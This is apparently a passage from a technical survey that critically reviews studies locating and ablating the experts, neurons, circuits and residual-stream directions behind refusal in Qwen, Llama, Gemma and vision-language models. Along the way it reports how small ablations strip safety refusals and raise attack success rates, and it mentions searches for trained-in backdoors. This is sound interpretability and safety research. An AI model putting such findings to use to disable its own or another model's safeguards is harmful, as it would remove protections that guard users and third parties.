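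*SAFEx* (2025) looked for safety experts by observing the router. It drew repeated samples of harmful requests and kept the experts that were among the most used in every sample. It then selected those that were no longer among the most used when the same requests were disguised as jailbreaks, on the reasoning that these experts control refusal. Disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in a Qwen3 model lowered its refusal rate by 22 percent, a large effect for so few experts, though the model still refused most of what it had refused before.

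How often the router uses an expert is a poor guide to the expert's role in refusal. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suppressed refusals in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral and OLMoE by subtracting a refusal direction from the whole residual stream, then tried to get the same effect with a direction taken from a single expert's output. The single-expert direction achieved 78 percent of the full effect on average when it could come from anywhere in the model, but 54 percent when it had to come from the layer and token position that had worked best for the whole stream. The experts that the router favored on harmful requests did not reliably provide the most effective directions.

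Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread unevenly through these models. Since all the experts in a layer receive the same residual stream, many could carry information about harm even if the model seldom uses them. ESI partly avoids this problem because it traces each weight's effect on the response, but Qi, Wu and colleagues didn't test individual experts.

### SafeSeek: learning which parts to switch off

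All of these methods score parts first and test them afterwards. In SafeSeek, Yu and colleagues instead search directly for a set of parts that has the desired effect, using gradient descent to set an on-off switch for each part. The parts can be weights, neurons, attention heads, whole layers or a combination of these. For safety behavior, Yu and colleagues mainly used attention heads together with MLP neurons.

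An on-off switch has no useful gradient, for the same reason that a chosen word has none. Yu and colleagues therefore assign each switch an adjustable number. The switch is on when the number is above a threshold, but training updates the number as if it controlled that part of the model smoothly.

The search learns two groups of switches at once. The first should leave a small circuit that refuses harmful requests by itself, while the second should leave nearly the whole model intact but without its refusals. Penalties keep the first group small, the second large, and the overlap between them low.

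Yu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table shows ASR in percent on requests from the dataset used in the search and on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents.

| Model | Requests | Intact model | Circuit removed | Only circuit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Same dataset | 0.8 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
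| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AgentHarm | 7.9 | 81.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same dataset | 0.3 | 99.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | AgentHarm | 6.3 | 94.2 | 7.8 |

In the Llama model, switching off only 3.03 percent of heads and 0.79 percent of neurons was enough to remove the safety behavior, and the effect carried over to AgentHarm. Unlike the noise experiment, this one measured utility directly, and the loss was modest. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69.7 to 64.2 percent in the Llama model, a loss of about an eighth of its above-chance accuracy, and from 77.1 to 74.9 percent in Qwen3-8B.

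The results for keeping only the circuit are much weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues conclude that the circuit is sufficient for safety, but they tested it only on harmful requests. In the Llama model, the circuit contained 0.32 percent of the heads, or about three, and 1.38 percent of the neurons. A model with so little left might refuse everything or write nonsense, and either would probably give an ASR near zero. Yu and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched for backdoors, hidden behaviors that they had trained into the models. One version of the search reduced a backdoor's ASR to zero, but the model also scored zero on math problems, and they attributed the low ASR to the model's collapse.

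In the main backdoor experiments, the isolated circuit showed the planted behavior only when the trigger was present, not on ordinary inputs. A similar test with harmless requests would show whether the safety circuit can distinguish them from harmful ones.

In the Llama model, the removed circuit also has about ten times as many heads as the kept one. The two circuits can't be the same set of parts, so the two tests together don't show that any one set is both necessary and sufficient.

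Adjusting switches until a model answers harmful requests is a kind of training, and a little ordinary fine-tuning can undo refusal too. The search might therefore find one of many small changes that make the model comply, even if the parts it switches off don't normally produce refusals. Yu and colleagues report no comparison with random sets of the same size. A more informative control would be to run the same search several times from different starting points and check whether it switches off the same parts.

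## Fifty neurons and the wording of refusals in Qwen3-4B

A model can stop giving its usual refusal and still not do what the user asked. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu of the security company Palo Alto Networks set 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in the open chat model Qwen3-4B to zero. They then gave the model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Most answers no longer contained the standard refusal, but the researchers counted only three that complied.

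### Scoring neurons by the first word of the answer

A refusal usually begins with a word such as "I" or "Sorry", and a compliant answer with one such as "Sure" or "Here". Researchers call the model's score for each possible next token a logit, and the refusal logit gap compares the two kinds of opening:

gap = (average logit of the refusal tokens) − (average logit of the compliance tokens)

A positive gap predicts a refusal. In intact models from three families, this prediction matched the model's answer on 94 to 100 percent of harmful prompts.

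A neuron's push is the fixed amount it adds to the gap per unit of activation. Suppose "Sorry" has the output vector (0, 1, −1) and "Sure" has (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−1, 1, −2). A neuron with the value vector (0, 1, −1) has a push equal to its dot product with that difference, 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, so an activation of 2 widens the gap by 6.

To find neurons that respond to the harmful part of a request, Liu, Li and Wu ran the model on 16 harmful prompts and on copies with misspelled keywords. A person can still read "fruad" as "fraud", but the model receives different tokens. The score for one prompt is

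score = push × (activation on the misspelled prompt − activation on the original)

This takes two runs per prompt and no gradients. Unlike Chen and colleagues' change score, it accounts for what the neuron writes to the residual stream.

The following two neurons show why the sign matters.

| Neuron | Push | Original activation | Misspelled activation | Score | Change in gap if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
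| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −6 |
| B | −3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | +6 |

The activations of neurons A and B change by the same amount, so a score based only on that change would rank them equally. But A promotes refusal and B suppresses it, and setting both to zero would leave the gap unchanged.

The published ranking uses the sign less than this example suggests, because the formula squares the scores to combine the prompts and then ranks neurons by size alone. A and B would still tie. This probably did little harm, since the 20 top-ranked neurons all have negative scores, like A. More than half of the 50 have a negative push, like B, but such a neuron can still support refusal if its activation is also negative.

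The push also includes only a neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. This favors neurons near the end of the network, and all 50 were in roughly the last fifth.

### Removing, copying and restoring

Liu, Li and Wu tested the neurons by ablation and by activation patching.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Set the 50 neurons to zero | Gap fell by 64% |
| Set 50 random neurons in the same layers to zero | Gap rose by 0.2% |
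| Set 50 random neurons in early layers to zero | Gap fell by 0.7% |
| Copy the 50 activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones | Accounted for 89.5% of the gap, and the model refused all 6 harmless prompts |
| Copy the original activations into runs on misspelled prompts | Restored 107.7% of the lost gap |

Removing the neurons shrank the gap and supplying their activations widened it, though random neurons are again an easy comparison.

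The ablation also worked on 200 HarmBench requests that were not used to choose the neurons. It reduced the gap on these requests by 56.6 percent, while ablating control neurons again changed it by only 0.2 percent. Removing 200 neurons instead of 50 reduced the gap by 71.3 percent, so the additional 150 contributed much less than the first 50.

Other components did little to compensate for the 50 removed neurons. The sum of the neurons' separate pushes, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, predicted the effect of removing them together to within 3.7 percent. If other components had compensated much, the actual effect would have been clearly smaller than predicted.

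When Liu, Li and Wu selected neurons separately from two random halves of the prompts, 47 of the 50 were the same. Part of this 94 percent overlap comes from the method itself, because a neuron's push depends only on the model's weights and is identical in both halves. The choice of refusal words affected the selection much more. Defining the gap with an entirely different refusal token left an overlap of only 30 percent, and the sets selected for successive words of "I can't provide" shared at most 5 of 50 neurons. The method seems to find neurons that produce particular words of a refusal.

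### Warnings in place of refusals

On AdvBench, ablating the 50 neurons changed the format of 80 percent of responses. The paper itemizes most of these changes.

| Label before and after | Responses | What the model wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to warning | 296 (57%) | A statement that the act is illegal or harmful, with no instructions |
| Refusal to unclear | 96 (18%) | Often the opening of a story or article |
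| Refusal to compliance | 3 (0.6%) | Harmful content with a disclaimer |
| Unclear to refusal | 7 (1.3%) | A refusal to discuss suicide methods |

Before the ablation, a typical answer began "I'm unable to assist with that request" and then called the act illegal and unethical. Afterwards, the model left out the opening sentence and wrote more about the legal consequences, but still gave its reason for declining. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, 70 percent of the reasons for not complying were ethical, like this one, and another 23 percent of cases were bare refusals.

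A keyword count could give very different attack success rates (ASRs) for these responses, depending on its list of refusal phrases. The list that Arditi and colleagues used contains phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm unable to", but not "illegal" or "unethical". If none of the warnings, unclear responses and compliant responses contained a listed phrase, the ASR would be about 76 percent. The list in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), which is used to detect refusals of harmless queries, includes both words. With that list, most of the warnings would count as refusals, and the ASR would fall below 20 percent. The count might also miss real compliance, because any answer with a disclaimer about illegality or the phrase "awesome coffee" would count as a refusal.

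The study's labels also have problems. Liu, Li and Wu do not state whether a person, a program or a judge model assigned them, but their examples suggest phrase matching. A response beginning "I am unable to provide information" was labeled unclear, while nearly the same response with "I cannot" was labeled a refusal. One of the three responses labeled compliant, at least in the part the paper prints, only states that hacking voting systems is illegal and unethical.

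The 96 unclear responses are more concerning for safety than the warnings, as Liu, Li and Wu also say. Some began a story glorifying suicide or an article denying climate change. If all 96 were harmful, the rate of harmful answers would be 19 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge model clearer written criteria. A disclaimer followed by the requested content counts as compliance, while a response on the harmful topic without the usable details counts as a refusal. Most of the warnings from Qwen3-4B would be refusals under these rules, and how the unclear responses were classified would depend on what the finished text contained.

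### Prompts that "flipped" to compliance

A smaller test in the same paper appears to give the opposite result. The intact model refused 14 of the 16 prompts used to find the neurons. With the top 50 neurons ablated, it complied with 12 of those 14, according to the paper. That is 86 percent, compared with 0.6 percent on AdvBench for the same model and number of neurons.

Chance can't explain such a difference. The most likely explanation is that the smaller test had only two labels, so anything other than a standard refusal counted as compliance. On AdvBench, about 76 percent of responses changed from a refusal to something else, which is equivalent to 10 or 11 of 14 prompts. However, the paper doesn't describe how the researchers labeled the 14 responses, which were at most 60 tokens long. The prompts might also have been unusually easy to affect, because the researchers had used them to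 choose the neurons. Without the responses, 12 out of 14 is poor evidence that the model gave harmful help.

A large fall in the gap also doesn't show that the model has moved any closer to complying, because the gap compares only two kinds of opening word and a warning may begin with neither. Suppose the logits are 20 for "I", 5 for "Sure" and 18 for "Hacking". The gap is 15 and the model writes "I". If an ablation lowers the logit of "I" to 11, the gap falls by 60 percent to 6, which still predicts a refusal. But the model now begins with "Hacking", perhaps to write that hacking is illegal.

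### Neurons for suicide-related requests

Liu, Li and Wu also scored neurons on suicide-related prompts alone. About two-thirds of the top 50 were the same as in the general ranking, but the neuron with the highest general score was not among the top 500. Different kinds of harmful request may thus depend on partly different neurons.

They also report that ablating the general set improved the responses to 7 of 17 suicide-related prompts. In these responses, "I am unable to" became "I cannot", which is firmer but doesn't change whether the model declined. In another case, the ablation turned a refusal to glorify suicide into the opening of a story. The difference between the two neuron rankings is better evidence of separate mechanisms than these changes in wording.

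### Partial effects in Llama and none in Gemma 2

Removing the top 50 neurons narrowed the gap by 61 percent in Qwen3-4B and by 39 percent in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-2-9B, removing 50 neurons had no effect, and neither did removing more.

The Llama result also shows the method's limits. With 50 neurons removed, Llama-3.2-3B still refused 7 of the 12 prompts it had refused before. With 1,000 removed, it refused none of them, but about half of its responses were degraded, so general damage could explain much of the change. The effect on the gap was also 11 to 37 percent larger than the sum of the separate pushes predicted, which suggests that the neurons' effects depended on one another.

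Liu, Li and Wu propose the FFN/Skip ratio to predict where ablation will work ("FFN" is another name for the MLP). The ratio is the last layer's contribution to the gap divided by the contribution already in the residual stream when it enters that layer. Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81 percent of the variation in how much ablation lowered the gap. Individual models can still differ considerably from the trend. For example, the gap fell by the same amount in Llama-3.2-3B, which has a ratio of 0.62, as in Gemma-3-4B, which has a ratio of 0.20. Liu, Li and Wu also give two values for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.22 and 0.36, and they chose their cutoffs after seeing the results.

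Gemma 2's MLP neurons may still matter to refusal even though the ablation had no effect. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Liu, Li and Wu found that their usual calculation of a neuron's contribution selects the wrong neurons in such models. They devised a correction, but ablating the right neurons might still have little effect if the rescaling partly compensates for what the ablation removes.

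Other evidence suggests the families have more in common. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured each layer's contribution to refusal words in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In every chat model, the MLPs contributed more than the attention heads to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the MLPs' largest contributions came near the end of the network. This is compatible with the ablation results, since many late neurons could each contribute a little without any 50 of them being essential.

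### High scores without causal effect

Liu, Li and Wu applied the method to eight behaviors of Qwen3-4B. For each, they changed the pair of prompts and the words that define the gap, then ablated the 50 highest-scoring neurons.

| Behavior | Change in gap after ablation |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −64% |
| Correcting a user's false claim instead of agreeing | −80% |
| Choosing between English and Chinese | 0% |
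| Recalling facts | 0% |
| Starting step-by-step reasoning | 0% |
| Recognizing math | 0% |
| Using tools | 0% |
| Writing code | 0% |

Any ranking of neurons has a top 50, whether or not those neurons matter. In the six cases without an effect, the neurons reacted strongly to the change in the prompt but had little influence on the output. Because the score multiplies these two quantities, a neuron with a large reaction and a small influence can still rank near the top. Even removing 200 of the language neurons didn't make the model switch from English to Chinese.

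The paper proposes that ablation works when training has taught the model to go against a tendency from pretraining, such as answering every request, and when MLP neurons carry the new behavior. This explanation fits refusal and the correction of false claims, but the researchers derived it from the same few behaviors it explains. Whatever their cause, the six negative results show that a high score should not count as evidence without an ablation test.

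### Comparison with gradient scores

Liu, Li and Wu compared their score with three gradient-based scores. The table shows the change in the refusal gap after ablation, using the best of the three gradient scores for each model.

| Model | Best gradient score, 10 neurons | Perturbation probing, 10 neurons | Best gradient score, 50 neurons | Perturbation probing, 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
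| Qwen3.5-2B | −2% | +5% | −32% | −29% |
| Qwen3-4B | −41% | −56% | −52% | −61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −32% | −26% | −63% | −57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −49% | −51% | −64% | −58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −19% | +4% | −49% | −34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25% | −11% | −43% | −30% |

The Llama results support the paper's conclusion that the better method depends on the model family, but the Qwen results are mixed. With 50 neurons, perturbation probing clearly outperformed the gradient methods only on Qwen3-4B, the model with the most detailed results in the paper. However, choosing the best of three gradient scores for each model gives the gradient methods an advantage.

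The result for 10 neurons in Qwen3-4B is also uncertain. These neurons lowered the gap by 56 percent in this comparison but by only 1.8 percent on the 200 HarmBench requests. The two figures for 50 neurons were much closer, at 61 and 57 percent.

Eswar and colleagues likewise found that the best method for choosing rows of weights differed between Llama and Qwen, so a score that works well in one model family may need to be tested again in another. In their experiments, two methods that selected largely different rows could both make a model refuse. Even a successful test therefore doesn't show that the selected rows are the only relevant components.

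### How robust is the behavior underneath?

Liu, Li and Wu interpret their results as evidence of a thin layer of standard refusals over more robust safety behavior. In their account, removing up to 50 neurons takes away the standard refusal, but the model still warns about harm even after they remove 500. They place the factual knowledge that the model uses to argue against harmful requests beneath the warnings, and none of their ablations eliminated it.

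*Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, a post by the company's security research team, Unit 42, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same experiment. It describes refusal as a thin layer that an attacker could disable, and recommends the company's own security products. The post mentions that 80 percent of responses changed format but omits that only three counted as compliant.

Fifty neurons strongly affect whether Qwen3-4B uses its standard refusal wording, and most of the warnings that replace it still decline the request. This is good evidence that the wording is a thin layer, at least in this model. The evidence that the behavior underneath is robust is weaker. The researchers chose the 500 neurons for their effect on refusal words, so neurons that produce warnings could have ranked low and stayed in place. The warnings survive one kind of ablation, but they are not robust in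 general. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found that other internal changes to Qwen3-4B produced successful attacks on 94 to 98 percent of JailbreakBench requests, according to two judge models.

It is also uncertain whether the warnings come from pretraining. Liu, Li and Wu compared the base and chat versions of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that all the weight changes above a certain size were in the attention layers. They infer that training sent new signals through existing MLP neurons. But many smaller changes to the MLPs could have mattered too. And when Zhou and colleagues restored the base model's attention weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model did not become much less safe.

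There is better evidence that pretraining gives a model the ability to recognize harm. Weng and colleagues could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by the internal activity of base models, and later training did not systematically make this easier. Later training did increase the MLPs' contribution to refusal words in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the network typically supplied 23 percent of this contribution before that training and 64 percent after it.

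A model can recognize harm without acting on it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open model whose developers also publish its training stages. This reduced the model's refusal rate from 25 percent to zero but hardly changed its ability to make moral judgments. The relationship between refusal and moral judgment varied by model family, with refusal in a Llama model drawing on a broader range of moral content.

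In experiments on other models, refusals also fell without a matching rise in harmful help, though the mismatch was not always as large. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, ablated 0.1 percent of MLP neurons in four Llama and four Qwen2.5 models. Refusal rates fell by an average of 54 percentage points in the Llama models and 67 in the Qwen models. Harmfulness scores from a judge model rose by an average of only 6 percent for Llama and 31 percent for Qwen. Many responses that no longer counted as refusals evidently gave little harmful help.

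In Qwen3.5-4B, a newer relative of Qwen3-4B, refusals and content changed together. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) identified a direction in the residual stream that harmful words activate, and weakened it just before the model began its answer. Explicit refusals fell by 8.0 percentage points, and answers that did what the user asked rose by 7.2. Strengthening the direction had the opposite effect, of almost the same size. They counted only explicit statements that the model can't or won't help as refusals, so a warning alone would not count. If weakening the direction had only replaced refusals with warnings, as the ablation mostly did in Qwen3-4B, compliance would have stayed about the same.

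## Backup neurons and harmful images in ten vision-language models

When Liu, Li and Wu ablated 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, other components did little to compensate. In other experiments, later parts of a model made up for much of what an ablation removed, so a search that tests each part only once can miss important ones. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a search to address this problem and applied it to ten vision-language models (VLMs), which read images as well as text. They used stricter statistical tests than the studies above.

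### Self-repair

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Suppose two neurons can raise a model's refusal score, but the second acts only when the first is silent.

| Neurons silenced | First adds | Second adds | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| First | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Silencing the first neuron alone removes 1 point and silencing the second alone removes none, but silencing both removes all 3. The second neuron is a backup, so it looks unrelated to refusal in the intact model. To find it, a researcher has to silence the first neuron and then test the second again.

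*The Hydra Effect* measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs suppressed the answer less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount recovered varied greatly between words and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Perhaps 30 percent of it came from normalization, the rescaling of the residual stream before the output. When an ablation shrinks the stream, this step amplifies what is left,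 with no backup involved.

Self-repair can also occur because a later neuron stops opposing an earlier one. If the earlier neuron adds 1.0 and the later one responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the earlier neuron lowers the total by only 0.3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair generally works this way. They gradually weakened the main components that four chat models use to judge statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those had effects that opposed the main components. A dormant backup would have stayed inactive at first and then switched on. The study covers a single task with one-word answers, so it doesn't show whether refusal works the same way.

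### Screening neurons by the model's behavior

Li, Zhang and colleagues searched about a million units in each model. They counted the gate and up parts of an MLP neuron separately and included the outputs of attention layers, so their "neurons" differ somewhat from the units that Chen and colleagues studied.

The search starts with 900 harmful and 900 harmless requests. The researchers labeled each request by whether the model refused or answered it, and kept the harmful requests that it refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They then trained classifiers on the activations at the last token of the prompt. Classifiers trained only to tell harmful requests from harmless ones might select neurons that respond to words like "weapon" but have no influence on refusal.

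This doesn't separate behavior from content as well as they suggest. Every refused request they kept is harmful and every answered one is harmless, so a neuron that responds to "weapon" can still activate differently on the two groups. Keeping harmful requests that the model answered would have made the screening stricter. As it is, only the later causal test can rule such neurons out.

The magnitude of a neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on refused and answered requests, divided by the typical spread within a group. The sign comes from the classifier. For example, a neuron that averages 1.2 on refused requests and 0.4 on answered ones, with a spread of 0.4, has a score of magnitude 2. In each model, between 1,800 and 2,300 neurons stood out clearly from the rest of their layer, and each round of the search tested up to 500 of them.

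### Why zero can mislead

To test a neuron, Li, Zhang and colleagues replace its activation with its average on harmless requests. Many other studies set it to zero, which isn't a natural resting value. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 4 on harmless requests and 6 on harmful ones. Only the difference of 2 is related to harm. Setting the activation to zero also removes the 4 that is present on every prompt, and that alone might make a refusal fail. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with its average removes the information that varies between prompts and keeps what is constant.

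Ahmad and colleagues put such replacements on a single scale, where +1 is a neuron's normal value and −1 is its value on the opposite kind of prompt. In the example, replacing 6 with 4 moves the neuron to −1, while zeroing it moves it to −5. Replacing 6 with the average over both kinds of request, 5, would move it to 0. Using the average on harmless requests therefore does more than remove the signal that a request is harmful, because it makes the neuron behave as if the request were harmless.

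Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can also distort the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that nearly any replacement produces a combination of activations that the model would almost never encounter. An older paper on image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), even found that zeroing did less damage than averaging. In the VLMs, replacing one neuron changed the length of the residual stream by less than half a percent on average, but that check doesn't cover replacing a hundred neurons together.

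### Control neurons and false discoveries

A neuron's effect is how much its replacement lowers the probability that the answer begins with the first token of one of 17 refusal phrases, averaged over 250 harmful requests. Almost any replacement changes this probability slightly. The researchers therefore gave the same treatment to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate list, drawn from each layer in proportion to its number of candidates. They then calculated

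Z = (candidate's effect − average control effect) / standard deviation of control effects

If the controls lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a candidate that lowers it by 0.9 points has a Z of 4. If the controls' effects are normally distributed, a value this high would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

Testing many neurons creates another problem. With 500 candidates and a 5 percent threshold, about 25 would pass by chance even if none mattered. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction sorts the candidates' p-values, the probabilities of getting such large effects by chance, from smallest to largest. It accepts the first k candidates, where k is the highest rank that satisfies

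p-value at rank k ≤ (k / 500) × 0.05

This should keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted neurons to 5 percent or less, or at most about 4 in a set of 76. It also makes a safety neuron harder to confirm when few others pass, because the threshold depends on how many do. When 76 of 500 pass, the weakest needs a Z of about 2.4, but a neuron that passes alone needs about 3.7.

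The calculation also assumes that the control effects follow a normal curve. 300 controls are too few to check how often ordinary neurons have effects so large that the curve predicts them in only one of 10,000. If a few ordinary neurons have very large effects, the true rate of false discoveries will be higher than calculated.

### Searching again after the first finds

After each of the first two rounds, Li, Zhang and colleagues held the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs and repeated the whole search, including the screening. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds. Across the ten models, the first round yielded 38 to 78 percent of the final set.

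The researchers interpret the neurons found in later rounds as backups, but some may have been important all along. Each round tests only part of the candidate list, and once the confirmed neurons are removed, the next round can test others that the earlier round did not.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell the two apart by measuring each component's effect before and after removing the main components and looking for growth. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, in which three attention heads help supply a name that completes a sentence. Removing these heads lowered the correct name's lead over its competitor, which was 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensated. Ranking heads by growth in effect placed a backup head above a non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best score measured only after the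 removal. Li, Zhang and colleagues do not report a before-and-after comparison for the neurons from their second and third rounds.

The search may also have stopped too soon in some models. In Gemma-4-31B the rounds found 64, 29 and 30 neurons, so a fourth round would probably have found more.

### How much refusal remained

The search found an average of 88 text safety neurons per model, about 0.01 percent of the total. Ablating them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same datasets, and by 2 to 21 points on another dataset, Do-Not-Answer. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted only substantive harmful content as compliance, so incoherent text shouldn't have inflated these figures.

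Other abilities changed little. Perplexity shifted by at most 7.4 percent, and by less than 2 percent in seven models. Accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. Scores on MMMU, which tests models with questions about images, also changed little. But the intact models scored only 20 to 31 percent on it, close to guessing on four-choice questions, so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

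The published results for the two datasets give the drops in refusal rate but not the starting rates. A larger test gives both. It uses 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. Each request is tested under eight conditions, ranging from no image to a harmful image.

| Model | Text neurons found | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 85% | 13% |
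| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 98% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 97% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 98% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 98% | 58% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 88% | 45% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 89% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 98% | 72% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 73% | 8% |

The average refusal rate fell from 92 to 49 percent. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the located neurons the dominant refusal pathway. That description fits Qwen3-VL-2B well, but four of the models still refused at least 70 percent of the requests.

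In some models, as in Qwen3-4B, the ablation mainly removed standard refusal phrases. On the text-only requests, the drop in Qwen3.5-9B's refusals was about 11 times as large when counted by keyword as when counted by the judge. This may be partly because the selection method scores neurons only by the opening token of a refusal.

The researchers tested the control neurons one at a time, so those tests don't provide a comparison for these results. They report no ablation of a random set of the same size. A stricter comparison would ablate the same number of candidates that passed the screening but failed the causal test.

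### The same search with harmful images

A VLM converts an image into tokens that its language model processes along with the words, so the same neurons could respond to harmful text and harmful images. To isolate the image's contribution, Li, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images and gave the model each one with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown.

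They found between zero and nine image safety neurons per model, 40 in all, even though this search covered an additional type of unit. Finding none in GLM-4.1V means little because the model refused only 5.7 percent of these prompts, but the same result for Gemma-4-31B is more striking because it refused over 90 percent, as measured by keyword matching.

The next table shows how ablating the image neurons changed refusal on held-out images from the same collection. It also shows how often the models refused harmful images from other sources, again with the neutral request.

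| Model | Image neurons | Change on held-out images | New images: intact | Text neurons ablated | Image neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 | −40 points | 62% | 38% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4 | −24 | 56% | 30% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3 | −7 | 89% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1 | −10 | 89% | 63% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | −34 | 93% | 61% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 8 | −40 | 51% | 42% | 56% |
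| InternVL3.5-8B | 5 | −3 | 58% | 44% | 56% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 9 | −9 | 55% | 31% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | – | 89% | 63% | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0 | – | 10% | 11% | – |

Ablating a single neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal of held-out images by 40 points, while ablating the model's 105 text neurons had lowered refusal of held-out text by only 21 points. But ablating the same image neuron slightly raised refusal of new images, and the image neurons in general didn't have consistent effects outside the original collection. The researchers suspect that these neurons respond to superficial features of the collection, in which 82.5 percent of the harmful images come from one dataset.

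Ablating the text neurons had a more consistent effect on the new images, lowering the average refusal rate from 65 to 46 percent. About 70 percent of the refusals remained, so most of them depend on something that neither search found.

### Does refusal depend mainly on text?

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request. Five of the ten models refused over 90 percent of directly harmful requests in every image condition. When a harmless, unrelated question came with a harmful image, nine models refused less than 26 percent of the time. This result is weak evidence of a gap in visual safety, since answering an unrelated question usually does no harm. The results for pictures of harmful text are more informative. With the neutral request, InternVL3.5-8B refused 58 percent of harmful images but 89 percent of images that showed a harmful request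 in words.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They tested 17 models, some with reasoning both on and off, on harmless and harmful requests with and without a blank white image. Adding the image clearly changed refusal in 17 of the 22 combinations of model and reasoning mode, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40 percent of risky-sounding but harmless requests without the image and 74 percent with it.

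The two sets of results are compatible. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose harmful requests that nearly all the models already refused, so an image could not increase refusal much, whereas many of the harmless requests in the other study were borderline. The wording of a request can matter more than the image overall, but an image can change refusal even when it contains nothing harmful.

### Five directions or fifty

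The claim that image safety is spread out also rests on a second experiment. Li, Zhang and colleagues used generalized eigenvalue decomposition to find the directions in the residual stream that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, then removed more and more of them. They conclude that text safety occupies about 5 directions and image safety at least 50.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also removed random directions. The table shows the percentage-point change in keyword refusals. The net columns subtract the effect of removing random directions.

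| Directions removed | Text | Text, net | Image | Image, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −30 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −4 | −33 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −5 | −40 | −27 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −4 | −43 | −27 |

Most of the apparently steady growth in the image effect up to 50 directions also occurs with random directions. After subtracting the random effect, the image effect is 25 points with one direction and 28 with 50. This is poor evidence that image safety needs 50 directions in this model, and one direction could even produce most of the effect.

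For text, the effect levels off after five directions, but it never exceeds 5 points after subtracting the random effect. The experiment barely affected text refusals, so it can't show that five directions contain text safety. Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals in text models by removing a single direction at every layer.

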